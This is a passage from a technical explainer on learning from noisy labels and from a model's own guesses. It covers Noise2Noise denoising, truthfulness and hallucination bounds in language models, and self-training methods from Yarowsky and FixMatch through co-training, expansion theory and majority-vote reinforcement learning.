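The visitor doesn't need to know the variances in advance. If she plots a few years of readings and fits the line that best predicts the right thermometer from the left, the line's slope will be close to 0.8. She can also compare other rules in the same way.

| Rule | Average squared error against the right thermometer | Average squared error against the true temperature |
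|---|---|---|
| Always say 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Repeat the left reading | 2 | 1 |
| Move four-fifths of the way from 20 to the left reading | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The two columns always differ by 1, the variance of the right thermometer's error. She can therefore rank the rules by accuracy using only the column she can measure.

### Removing noise from images

*Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) used this principle to train networks to remove noise from photographs without clean examples. It trained a network to predict one noisy version of an image from another version with different noise. The network can't predict the new noise, so its best prediction is the average of all the possible noisy versions, which is the clean image.

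On three standard sets of test images, the network trained on noisy images scored 31.61 decibels for closeness to the clean originals. The same network trained on clean images scored 31.63, and a widely used conventional method scored 30.89. Training on noisy images can be the better choice when the number of exposures is limited. Lehtinen and colleagues considered a limit of 2,000 noisy exposures, with 19 needed to produce one clean image by averaging. Photographing 1,000 scenes twice each gave better results than photographing 100 scenes 20 times each.

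The average isn't always the right thing to recover. When Lehtinen and colleagues printed random text over the images, the average shifted towards the colour of the text. They switched to a loss that recovers the median, which works as long as the text covers any given pixel less than half the time. When they replaced 90% of the pixels with random colours, the original colour was still the most common one, and a loss that targets the most common value recovered it with little bias. Overexposure is harder to handle because a camera records the same maximum for everything above a certain brightness, which makes the average too dark.

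*Noise2Noise* needs two readings of everything. Batson and Royer (2019), in *Noise2Self*, showed how to manage with one, by hiding some pixels of a noisy image and predicting them from the others. Let *x* be the noisy image, *y* the clean one and *f* the function that removes the noise. They assume that

1. the noise averages zero, so that the average of *x* for a given *y* is *y*;
2. given the clean image, the noise in the hidden pixels is independent of the noise in the rest;
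3. *f* doesn't use a hidden pixel's own value when it predicts that pixel.

Then, if every pixel takes a turn at being hidden,

$$E\,\|f(x)-x\|^2 = E\,\|f(x)-y\|^2 + E\,\|x-y\|^2$$

The learner can measure the error on the left side. The first term on the right is the error we want to know, and the last term is the variance of the noise, which is the same for every *f*. In the thermometer example, the equation is 1.8 = 0.8 + 1.

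The proof is to write *f*(*x*) − *x* as (*f*(*x*) − *y*) − (*x* − *y*), square it and average. This gives the two terms on the right and a cross term, −2 times the average product of *f*(*x*) − *y* and the noise, *x* − *y*. For a given clean image, the prediction of a pixel is independent of the noise in that pixel, so the average product equals the product of the two averages. The noise averages to zero, so the cross term is zero.

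The third condition prevents the learner from getting a good score by copying its input. A simple way to remove noise from an image is to replace each pixel with the median of a disc around it, but the right radius is hard to choose. If the disc includes the pixel itself, a radius of zero copies the noisy image and gets a perfect score. Batson and Royer left out the centre, making the disc a "donut", and found that a radius of 3 gave the lowest error against the noisy image. The same radius was also best when they compared the results with the clean image.

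But a pixel's own value contains information. Mixing some of it back in afterwards raised the donut filter's score from 27.5 to 28.2 decibels, and *Noise2Same* (2020) presents a method that drops the third condition. Hiding the pixel also erases any detail that can't be predicted from its neighbours, such as a faint star that occupies a single pixel.

### A bias in both readings

Now suppose that both thermometers hang above the inn's stove and read 3 degrees too high. When the left one reads 28, the best prediction for the right one is 27, but the true temperature is probably about 24. The visitor's rule still has an average squared error of 1.8 against the right thermometer, so she sees no sign of a problem, but its error against the true temperature is now 9.8. If she had a rule that gave the true temperature exactly, its error against the right thermometer would be 10, and she would reject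 it.

More readings wouldn't help, because the learner recovers whatever the two readings have in common. *Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025) explains that in *Noise2Noise*, the network can't learn the random noise, so it captures the structure that is consistent between the two images. The heat from the stove is as consistent between readings as the temperature of the room, so the learner recovers it too.

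### Right and wrong answers in the same text

Errors in text can't average out to zero the way errors in temperature readings can. If a church is older than a bridge, every writer who gets this wrong will say that the bridge is older. A language model also learns how often each answer occurs, rather than averaging the answers. If a problem appears once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, a model that matched these frequencies would give each answer a probability of one half.

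In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models do better than this. He generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic and algebra, including some differentiation, and wrote a correct and an incorrect solution for each. In one version of the text, the incorrect solutions contained random errors. In another, they followed a systematic false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*. He trained models from scratch and calculated the probability they gave the correct solution as a share of the total for that solution and every incorrect one his program could have generated. A share of 50% means no preference.

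In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the false rule. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable, but the share was still only 49.3% when Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length. The model therefore did not favor the truth over the false rule. The truth had a modest advantage over random errors, but smaller models showed none on this text. On a second set of problems, that advantage appeared at 12 million parameters, and the correct solution's share reached 59.4% at 86 million.

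Researchers usually measure such preferences by comparing the correct answer with one incorrect answer, which exaggerates the effect. Krestnikov's random errors could take 12 different forms on average. A model with no preference would give 50% to the correct answer and about 4% to each of the 12 wrong ones, so the correct answer would seem to have 92% of the probability when compared with only one of them. In the real model, comparing the correct solution only with the incorrect one in the training text raised its share from 59.0% to 77.6%. The correct solution also had the higher average probability per token in 87.4% of pairs.

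Another experiment with his smallest model isolates this problem. When he replaced one false rule with two and chose between them at random, the model favoured the correct answer in 79% of pairs, up from 47%. But the correct answer's share of the total probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

Splitting the errors among different wrong answers can still help in practice, because a model that always writes the most probable continuation will give the right answer as long as it is more probable than each wrong one separately. This resembles the images in which most pixels were wrong but the original colour was still the most common. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a false rule.

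Krestnikov also varied how easily a model could predict which wrong answer would appear. In the last row below, each wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed numbers, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem.

| How the text chose its wrong answers | Correct share, 474 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
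| By one false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| From a table, using a digit that the model could see | 43.4% | 43.7% |

In the last row, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability in the smaller model when compared with the false answer alone, so the row doesn't show that the models found the false answer more probable. The low share may reflect less confidence in the correct answer rather than more in the false one.

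The models did prefer the correct solution to one false rule, which added a fixed number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. At 86 million parameters, they preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of pairs. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it isn't settled which properties of a false rule keep models from preferring the correct one. His models are also far smaller than commercial ones. But the frequency of a false rule clearly matters. When 60% of the solutions followed a false rule, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%.

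### Falsehoods that people repeat

In ordinary text, the closest equivalent to a false rule is a popular misconception. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a model's false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it is highly probable given the text the model learned from. They wrote 817 questions to provoke such answers, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

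Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest said you get seven years of bad luck. We would expect this if larger models are better at imitating what people write. However, Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently got right, so GPT-3's score is weak evidence of how often it repeated misconceptions in general.

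The trend has since reversed. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report that the highest scores now often come from the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA (Score)*, a table of benchmark results, lists a score of 81.88 for the open-weight model Qwen3-235B in May 2026. These scores don't show that predicting text overcomes misconceptions, because developers train such models further after the text-prediction stage. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this further training reduces common misconceptions.

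The multiple-choice scores are also hard to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues replaced it with a version that has two options per question. Even in the new version, *judging by the cover* reports that six surface features, including an answer's length and whether it opens with a negation, help to distinguish true answers from false ones.

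### How prediction could produce a truth feature

A representation of truth can help a language model predict false statements as well as true ones. It would be no use to a model that only counted how often people make a claim. Counting was all a model could do in the earlier example of ten letters about the church and the bridge, because the letters were otherwise identical. Real letters differ, so a model can predict the next sentence better by giving true statements more probability when the writer has got other names and dates right, and false statements more probability when the writer has made several mistakes.

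In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models group truthful writers by features their texts share, such as a formal style, and they call such a group a *persona*. To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions, on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers to the remaining questions truthful before this training and 74% afterwards. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10%. Because the questions were largely unrelated, Joshi and colleagues concluded that training on true answers had switched the model to a truthful persona.

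Surface patterns in TruthfulQA weaken this evidence. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the correct answer, and a model could learn this pattern without learning to tell true from false. On 83 questions from a different collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, but training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

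Their second experiment used invented arithmetic. Each symbol had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and named agents wrote equations using one or the other. When some agents were truthful about every symbol and others about none, a model could predict how an agent would use a symbol without any examples of that agent using it. If the agent had been truthful about three symbols, the model predicted that it would be truthful about the fourth. This stopped working when each agent with examples for every symbol was truthful about only some of them. The model then predicted that the most truthful of the other agents would use the false meaning of the fourth symbol.

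Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each symbol to call true. The model learned which answers go together, but the label swap arises again because nothing in the equations showed which group of answers was true.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a truth feature can form even when true and false texts don't differ in style, as long as true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. In a set of 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked about 2.1% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This support is indirect, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. For example, if an article correctly reports that a strike was cancelled, the strike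 is labeled false even though the article's statement is true.

They then built a very small language model and trained it on sequences such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo", in which each subject has one correct attribute. In most sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. Within about 1,000 training batches, the model had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them even in false sequences. After about 7,500 batches, it began to separate true sequences from false ones and became less confident in the false ones.

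An even simpler version shows how this can work:

1. On reading a subject, the network recalls the attribute it has memorised for it.
2. On reading the attribute in the text, it subtracts that attribute from the one it recalled. If they match, they cancel, and if they don't, both leave traces.
3. The network then rescales its activations to a standard size. When the first pair has cancelled, the recalled attribute of the next subject makes up more of the total, so the network predicts it more confidently.

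If half the sequences are true, distinguishing true sequences from false ones reduces the model's prediction loss by up to one bit per sequence. If 99% are true, it reduces the loss by only about 0.08 bits, but the feature still formed.

A real model, Llama 3 8B, shows signs of something similar. It was 4.55 times less likely to complete a statement correctly when the statement followed two false sentences instead of two true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction that separates true sentences from false ones raised the probability of a correct completion again. Ravfogel and colleagues still regard their small model as a proof of concept, and doubt that large models use exactly the same mechanism.

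In the small model, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject, and the false ones vary at random. If careful writers all shared a mistake, a feature formed this way would classify the mistake as true.

### Facts with no pattern

A system can predict a hidden piece of data only if the rest of the data contains clues to it. There were none for the faint star, and there are none for a stranger's birthday. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calculates how often we should expect a model to invent facts of this kind, even if its training text contains no errors.

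Suppose a model learns from 1,000 birthday notices, 200 of which are about people who appear only once. A rule that goes back to Alan Turing uses that share, 20%, to estimate the chance that the next notice will be about someone new. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% probability to notices about new people. Their birthdays aren't in its data, so when it writes such a notice, it will get the date wrong 364 times out of 365.

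Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training documents. The bound assumes that, given the training documents, the unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, and it gives no reason to expect mistakes about books or articles that the training text mentions many times. Models have often invented references, but this must have another cause.

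The bound is also too weak for the birthday example. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which is far more than the 20% we started with. Kalai and colleagues improved on this in 2025, in a version that covers questions and allows "I don't know" as an answer. If *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer, *N* the number of examples and δ the miscalibration, then for birthdays

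$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With 100 million examples, *s* = 20% and no miscalibration, the error rate must be at least 18.0%. Some calibrated method can provably keep it to about 20.1%, so the lower bound can't be raised much.

Their proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. A calibrated model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, minus small corrections. No classifier can do better than guess about birthdays it has never seen. Calibration matters because ordinary training produces it. If raising or lowering the probability of all the accepted statements together would reduce the loss, training would make that change.

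Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it wouldn't be calibrated to ordinary text. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this trade-off between calibration and hallucination in a controlled setting. When they deliberately made models overconfident about facts the models had learned well, the models hallucinated less. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a more abstract problem where an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new ones. For some collections of languages, this is possible only if the algorithm may keep making mistakes at a certain rate, and for others it is impossible whatever error rate is allowed.

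The birthday bound limits what a model writes, not how accurate its beliefs can be. A model that gives every date about the same probability is right about how little it knows, and is wrong only when it has to name one. Kalai and colleagues attribute models' frequent guessing to the way developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar argument about training on human preferences, since people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

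Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. Scoring these tests requires an answer key, but a calibrated model could apply the same threshold to its own probabilities without one.

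## Self-training on a model's own guesses

In self-training, a model can use a confidence threshold to choose which of its own guesses to learn from. It gets no further information about the correct answers after the first few labels, so it isn't obvious why more rounds of guessing and retraining should help.

The bricks from the earlier example show how they can. Old bricks have thicknesses centred on 50 mm and new ones on 65 mm. This time the visitor has two dated bricks, an old one of 53 mm and a new one of 70 mm. She puts her cutoff halfway between them, at 61.5 mm, which misdates 6.1% of all bricks. She then keeps every guess, to simplify the arithmetic, and treats them all as correct. She moves the cutoff halfway between the average thicknesses of the bricks she called old and those she called new, which puts it at 58.4 mm. Repeating this moves it to 57.6 and finally 57.5, where it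 misdates only 0.6%.

### From pattern detectors to word meanings

Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed an early version of self-training. A machine that learned from a teacher to detect an unknown pattern in noise eventually became the best possible detector. When it learned from its own output instead, it fell short of that, but Scudder calculated that it would do almost as well in any practical case.

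In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995), Yarowsky used self-training to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words such as "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory. He had 7,538 unlabeled uses of "plant".

1. He chose one seed word for each meaning, "life" and "manufacturing", and labelled the uses that occurred with either. This covered about 2% of them.
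2. His program looked for other words that separated the two labelled groups. "Animal" turned out to indicate a living thing, and "employee" a factory.
3. The program used these clues to label more examples, kept the labels whose probability was above a threshold, and went back to step 2.

The program also assumed that a word usually keeps one meaning throughout a document. In Yarowsky's hand-labelled examples, this was true 99.8% of the time when a word appeared more than once. The assumption helped the program label sentences with no familiar clues and correct some mistakes.

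On 12 ambiguous words, the program's average accuracy was 96.5%. Without the assumption about documents, self-training scored 95.5%, and the same kind of classifier trained on hand-labelled examples scored 96.1%.

### FixMatch

Researchers later adapted self-training to neural networks, and Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, describe three related techniques:

- *Pseudo-labelling* treats the network's most probable answer as correct if its probability is high enough.
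- *Entropy minimisation* penalises undecided answers. Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. Reducing it usually makes the network more confident in the answer it already preferred.
- *Consistency regularisation* penalises the network for giving different answers to altered versions of the same image.

None of these techniques penalizes a network that labels every photograph "cat" with complete confidence. Something else, usually the labelled examples, has to rule that out.

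FixMatch combines pseudo-labelling with consistency regularisation. For each unlabelled photograph, it works like this:

1. Make a slightly altered copy by shifting the photograph a little and sometimes flipping it.
2. Ask the network to classify the copy. If its highest probability is at least 0.95, use that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise, skip the photograph for now.
3. Make a second copy and distort it heavily, for example by changing its colours and covering part of it.
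4. Train the network to give the pseudo-label for the distorted copy.

If *q* is the network's highest probability for the first copy and *p* is the probability it gives the same class for the distorted copy, the loss is

$$-\ln p \;\text{ if } q \ge 0.95, \qquad 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

For example, if the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.97 for the first copy and 0.40 for the second, the loss is 0.92. Training reduces the sum of these losses and the ordinary loss on the labelled photographs.

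Sohn and colleagues tested FixMatch on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Labelled photographs | Pseudo-labelling alone | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 83.9% | 95.7% |
| 250 | 50.2% | 94.9% |
| 40 | Not tested | 88.6% |
| 10 | Not tested | 64.3% (median) |

The network needs a slightly altered copy to make a good guess and a heavily distorted copy to learn something from that guess. When Sohn and colleagues altered both copies only slightly, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to chance. When they distorted both heavily, training failed early.

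These were among the best results of their time. *DoubleMatch* (2022) describes research on learning from few labels as dominated by methods that combine the same two techniques. By 2024, developers typically started with a network already trained on other data, and often took their pseudo-labels from a language model. A language model can also learn from its own answers through reinforcement learning that rewards it for giving its most frequent answer.

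### Clusters and independent views

Self-training worked on the bricks because they form two clusters that match their dates. If the clusters came from two brickmakers instead, self-training would move the cutoff to the same place, but the dates would be no better than guesses.

Other methods rely on two separate sets of clues, or *views*, for each example. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) looked for university course pages on the web. One view was the words on a page, and the other was the words in links pointing to it. Co-training trains a separate classifier on each view. Each classifier labels the pages it is most confident about and adds them to a shared training set, so each can learn from the other's guesses.

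Their theorem assumes that either view alone is enough to classify every page correctly. It also assumes that the views are conditionally independent, which means that among course pages, the words on a page don't help predict the words in its links, and the same is true among other pages. The third assumption is that an algorithm can learn the correct rule for the second view from examples with random labelling errors. Under these assumptions, the algorithm can reach any desired accuracy with enough unlabelled pages and a weak clue from the first view. The clue must be reasonably common, and pages that have it must be noticeably more likely to be course pages.

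Suppose that 22% of pages are course pages, that 10% of all pages contain the word "handouts", and that 60% of those are course pages. "Handouts" then appears on 27% of course pages and 5% of others. Because the views are independent, these rates don't depend on what the links contain. A link phrase that people use only for course pages will lead to a page containing "handouts" 27% of the time, and a phrase they use only for other pages will do so 5% of the time. With enough unlabelled pages, the learner can distinguish the two kinds of phrase, even though nearly three-quarters of course pages don't contain "handouts".

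This wouldn't work if every link repeated the text of the page. "Handouts" would appear in a link exactly when it appeared on the page, so the second view would only repeat the learner's original clue. Blum and Mitchell thought their theorem suggested why full independence isn't really plausible, presumably because it would make learning so easy.

One test of co-training used 1,051 web pages from four universities and started with 12 labels. The task was to identify course pages. After 30 rounds, the two classifiers together had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when they learned from the 12 labels alone. Classifying every page as a non-course page would have given an error rate of 22%.

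Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, showed that co-training can work under a much weaker condition than independence. Suppose that pages and links each fall into clusters by their wording. Independence requires every cluster of course pages to occur with every cluster of course links. In one of the paper's examples, each cluster occurs with only three clusters of the other kind, but labels can still spread from a page cluster to three link clusters, and from those to more page clusters. This works as long as no group of clusters is nearly cut off from the rest, a condition the paper calls *expansion*. Expansion would fail if physics and history courses had no wording or links in common, because labels for physics courses would never reach the history courses.

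Mistakes can spread in the same way. Balcan and colleagues analysed what happens when the two views disagree about a small share of examples. At first, the number of correctly labelled examples grows exponentially, while the accuracy of the labels falls only gradually. Once the classifiers have found most of the true examples, further rounds add mostly mistakes, and the accuracy of the labels can fall quickly.

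### How correct neighbours outweigh mistakes

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) uses expansion to explain why a network can become more accurate than its own pseudo-labels. A *teacher* model supplies the pseudo-labels, and a *student* model learns from them. Two examples are *neighbours* if allowed changes, such as a distortion or a very small adjustment, can turn both into the same image.

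A class *i* satisfies (*a*, *c*)-expansion if every set *V* that makes up at most a share *a* of the class satisfies

$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\}$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of class *i* that a set contains, and $\mathcal{N}(V)$ is *V* together with all its neighbours. With *c* = 6, any 2% of cat photographs must have a neighbourhood that covers at least 12% of them.

The theorem has three conditions:

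1. The teacher is wrong on less than a third of every class. Let $\bar a$ be its error rate on the class where it does worst.
2. Every class satisfies ($\bar a$, $\bar c$)-expansion, with $\bar c$ greater than 3. The bound uses *c*, the smaller of $\bar c$ and 1/$\bar a$.
3. Classes are well separated. For at most a share μ of examples, an allowed change alters the correct answer.

The student must balance agreement with the teacher against consistency. It minimises

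$$\frac{c+1}{c-1} \times \text{disagreement} + \frac{2c}{c-1} \times \text{inconsistency}$$

where disagreement is the share of examples on which it contradicts the teacher, and inconsistency is the share on which some allowed change alters its answer. Wei and colleagues prove that

$$\text{student's error} \le \frac{2}{c-1} \times \text{teacher's error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of every class, *c* is 6 and μ is 0.1%. The student's error is then at most 4% + 0.24% = 4.24%. At *c* = 3, the bound would be no better than the teacher's error. A neighbourhood can't be larger than the whole class, so *c* can't exceed 10 here, and the bound can't fall below 2.2%.

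To see why, suppose a teacher calls 100 of 1,000 cat photographs dogs, and a student always gives neighbours the same answer, so μ is zero. If the student repeats 30 of the teacher's mistakes, it must also call all their neighbours dogs. With *c* = 6, that makes at least 180 photographs, and the teacher labelled at least 80 of those correctly. The student therefore contradicts at least 80 correct labels, as well as the 70 wrong labels it fixed.

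| Teacher's mistakes the student repeats | Wrong labels it contradicts | Correct labels it contradicts | Total disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 or more | At least 100 |
| 20 | 80 | At least 20 | At least 100 |
| 30 | 70 | At least 80 | At least 150 |
| 100 | 0 | At least 500 | At least 500 |

A student that classified every photograph correctly would disagree with the teacher only 100 times. The best student can therefore repeat at most 20 of the teacher's mistakes. It can also make at most 20 new ones, since more would push the total above 100. That gives at most 40 errors in 1,000 photographs, which is the 4% in the bound.

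The argument fails for an isolated group of examples. If no allowed change connects hairless cats to other cats, and the teacher labels them all as dogs, the student can repeat the mistake without penalty.

Expansion is also hard to check, because it is a property of all the images that could occur, and the images in a training set are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore used an image generator to look for neighbours, and found misclassified images near correctly classified ones. Their main theorem describes the best possible student on the whole distribution, but they also prove versions for finite training sets.

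### Students that outdo weak teachers

Expansion can also explain how a strong model learns from a much less capable teacher. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) studied teachers that mislabel some examples and leave others unlabeled. A student might correct some of the mistakes and do well on the unlabeled examples. A large study by Burns and colleagues had already found that strong language models often outperform the weaker models that supply their labels.

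Wei and colleagues' theorem counts an answer as consistent only if it stays the same under every allowed change to the input. Lang and colleagues proved similar bounds under the more realistic assumption that the student gives most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours. They also showed that one of their theorems includes Blum and Mitchell's co-training setting as a special case.

They tested the idea on film reviews with a very crude teacher. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a simple classifier that used sentence representations from SentenceBERT, a network already trained on other text. The student's results below are the worst of five runs.

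| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error where it gave a label | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error where the teacher gave no label | 16% | 29% |

The student did much better than its teacher on negative reviews but slightly worse on positive ones. The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, and the theorem guaranteed an improvement only for negative reviews. The result fits the theory, but it is only one small test.

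The student's advantage over the teacher depends on the teacher's mistakes being hard for it to copy. A student that only counted words could copy the teacher perfectly, mistakes included, by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then learn nothing about the remaining reviews. By the same reasoning, even a more capable student might copy a teacher's mistakes if they followed a rule it could easily represent, such as a popular misconception.

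### Confirmation bias

A model that trains on its own mistakes can become more confident in them. Suppose the visitor finds bricks with a maker's mark, and 40% of them are old. She has dates for only four, and by chance three of those are old, so she is 75% confident that any marked brick is old. She then uses this guess to record 100 undated marked bricks as old. Now 103 of the 104 bricks in her records are labelled old, and her confidence rises to 99%.

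The pseudo-labels also make it harder to change her mind. If she then dates ten more marked bricks and finds that four are old, her estimate falls only to 94%. Without the pseudo-labels, it would have fallen to 50%. If she had instead recorded each undated brick as 75% likely to be old, her estimate would have stayed at 75%, but the ten new dates would still have lowered it only to 72%.

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), Arazo, Ortego and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 and used two remedies. The first, *mixup*, makes the network less overconfident by training it on blends of two images and their labels, mixed in the same proportions. The second guarantees at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100. With 500 labels, a batch would otherwise contain only about one labelled image.

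| Error rate | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With mixup and 16 labelled images per batch | 13.7% | 6.9% |

A network trained only on the 500 labelled images had an error rate of 43.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because that network used additional training techniques and a different test set, but it suggests that simple pseudo-labelling can be worse than ignoring the unlabelled images.

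Early mistakes matter most because the network trains on them the longest. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias was worse with fewer labels. Adding pseudo-labels from clustering helped more at the start of training than later.

### How much depends on the first labels

Yarowsky's results for the word "sake", which can mean a benefit or a drink, show how much the choice of seed words can matter. With one seed word for each meaning, his program was 59.6% accurate, well below the 82.8% it would have scored by always choosing the more common meaning. With seed words from dictionary definitions, it was 95.8% accurate. The program could drop a label when later evidence weakened it, but Yarowsky warned that strong misleading clues could still become entrenched.

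FixMatch was just as sensitive when it had only one labelled photograph per class. With randomly chosen photographs, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%. When Sohn and colleagues chose the most typical photographs, median accuracy was 78%, and when they chose the least typical, accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. However, they ranked the photographs using models trained on all the labels, so nobody could choose photographs this way when labels are scarce.

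Theoretical guarantees often assume a good initial classifier too. Amini and colleagues describe a proof that self-training can find the correct rule for some simple linear models with fewer labels than ordinary training needs, provided the first classifier is already good enough.

With no labels at all, self-training can still find the right groups if the data are favourable. Wei and colleagues prove this for a learner that looks for the most consistent classifier. They require it to assign enough examples to every class, since putting everything in one class would be perfectly consistent. If every set of up to half a class expands by a factor *c* greater than 1, and no class is too small, the error is at most

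$$\max\left\{\frac{c}{c-1},\, 2\right\} \mu$$

For *c* = 1.5 and μ = 0.1%, that is 0.3%. But this figure counts errors only after someone has named the groups correctly, and unlabelled data can't supply those names.

Blum and Mitchell's theorem requires a weak clue for the same reason. If the two views are independent, only four rules make them agree on every page: the correct rule, its reverse, calling every page a course page, and calling none a course page. A clue only slightly better than chance is enough to identify the correct rule.

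A language model can provide such a clue without any labels for the task, because it can guess the answers from what it learned in earlier training. Self-training may improve these guesses if most of them are already right, but if a common misconception makes most of them wrong, it may make the model more consistently wrong. The model's confidence can rise in either case.

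## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A language model chooses each word at random according to the probabilities it calculates, so it may answer the same question differently each time. A simple way to improve on its first guess is to ask the question many times and take the most common answer. Developers can then train the model to give that answer more often.

### Voting among a model's own answers

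*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced voting over a model's sampled answers. The developer samples many step-by-step solutions and takes the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The idea is that different correct solutions end in the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. C. I. Lewis made much the same argument about agreement among witnesses.

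*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when it generated one solution per problem, and 74.4% when the answer was chosen by a vote among 40 solutions.

The correct answer can win with far less than half the votes. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over ten wrong answers, each of those gets only 7%, and a vote over many samples will almost always pick the correct answer. But if one tempting wrong answer gets 35%, the vote will almost always pick that one instead.

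Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trace the vote's errors to two causes. One is chance in sampling, which can make the vote miss the model's most likely answer, though this becomes exponentially less likely as the number of samples grows. The other is that the model's most likely answer is wrong, in which case, as in Condorcet's theorem, more samples make the vote more likely to return that wrong answer. This second problem is undetectable from the votes alone, because a 60–40 split looks the same whichever answer is right.

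### Turning the vote into a reward

In 2025, two groups used the vote to train models. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, and Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe nearly the same procedure:

1. Sample several dozen solutions to a question from the current model.
2. Take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each solution that ends in that answer and 0 to the others.
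4. Adjust the model's parameters to make solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with more questions, taking each new vote from the updated model.

For example, if 12 of 32 solutions agree with the pseudo-label, the average reward is 0.375. Those 12 score 0.625 above the average, and the other 20 score 0.375 below it. If all 32 agree, every reward equals the average, so the question has no effect on the model.

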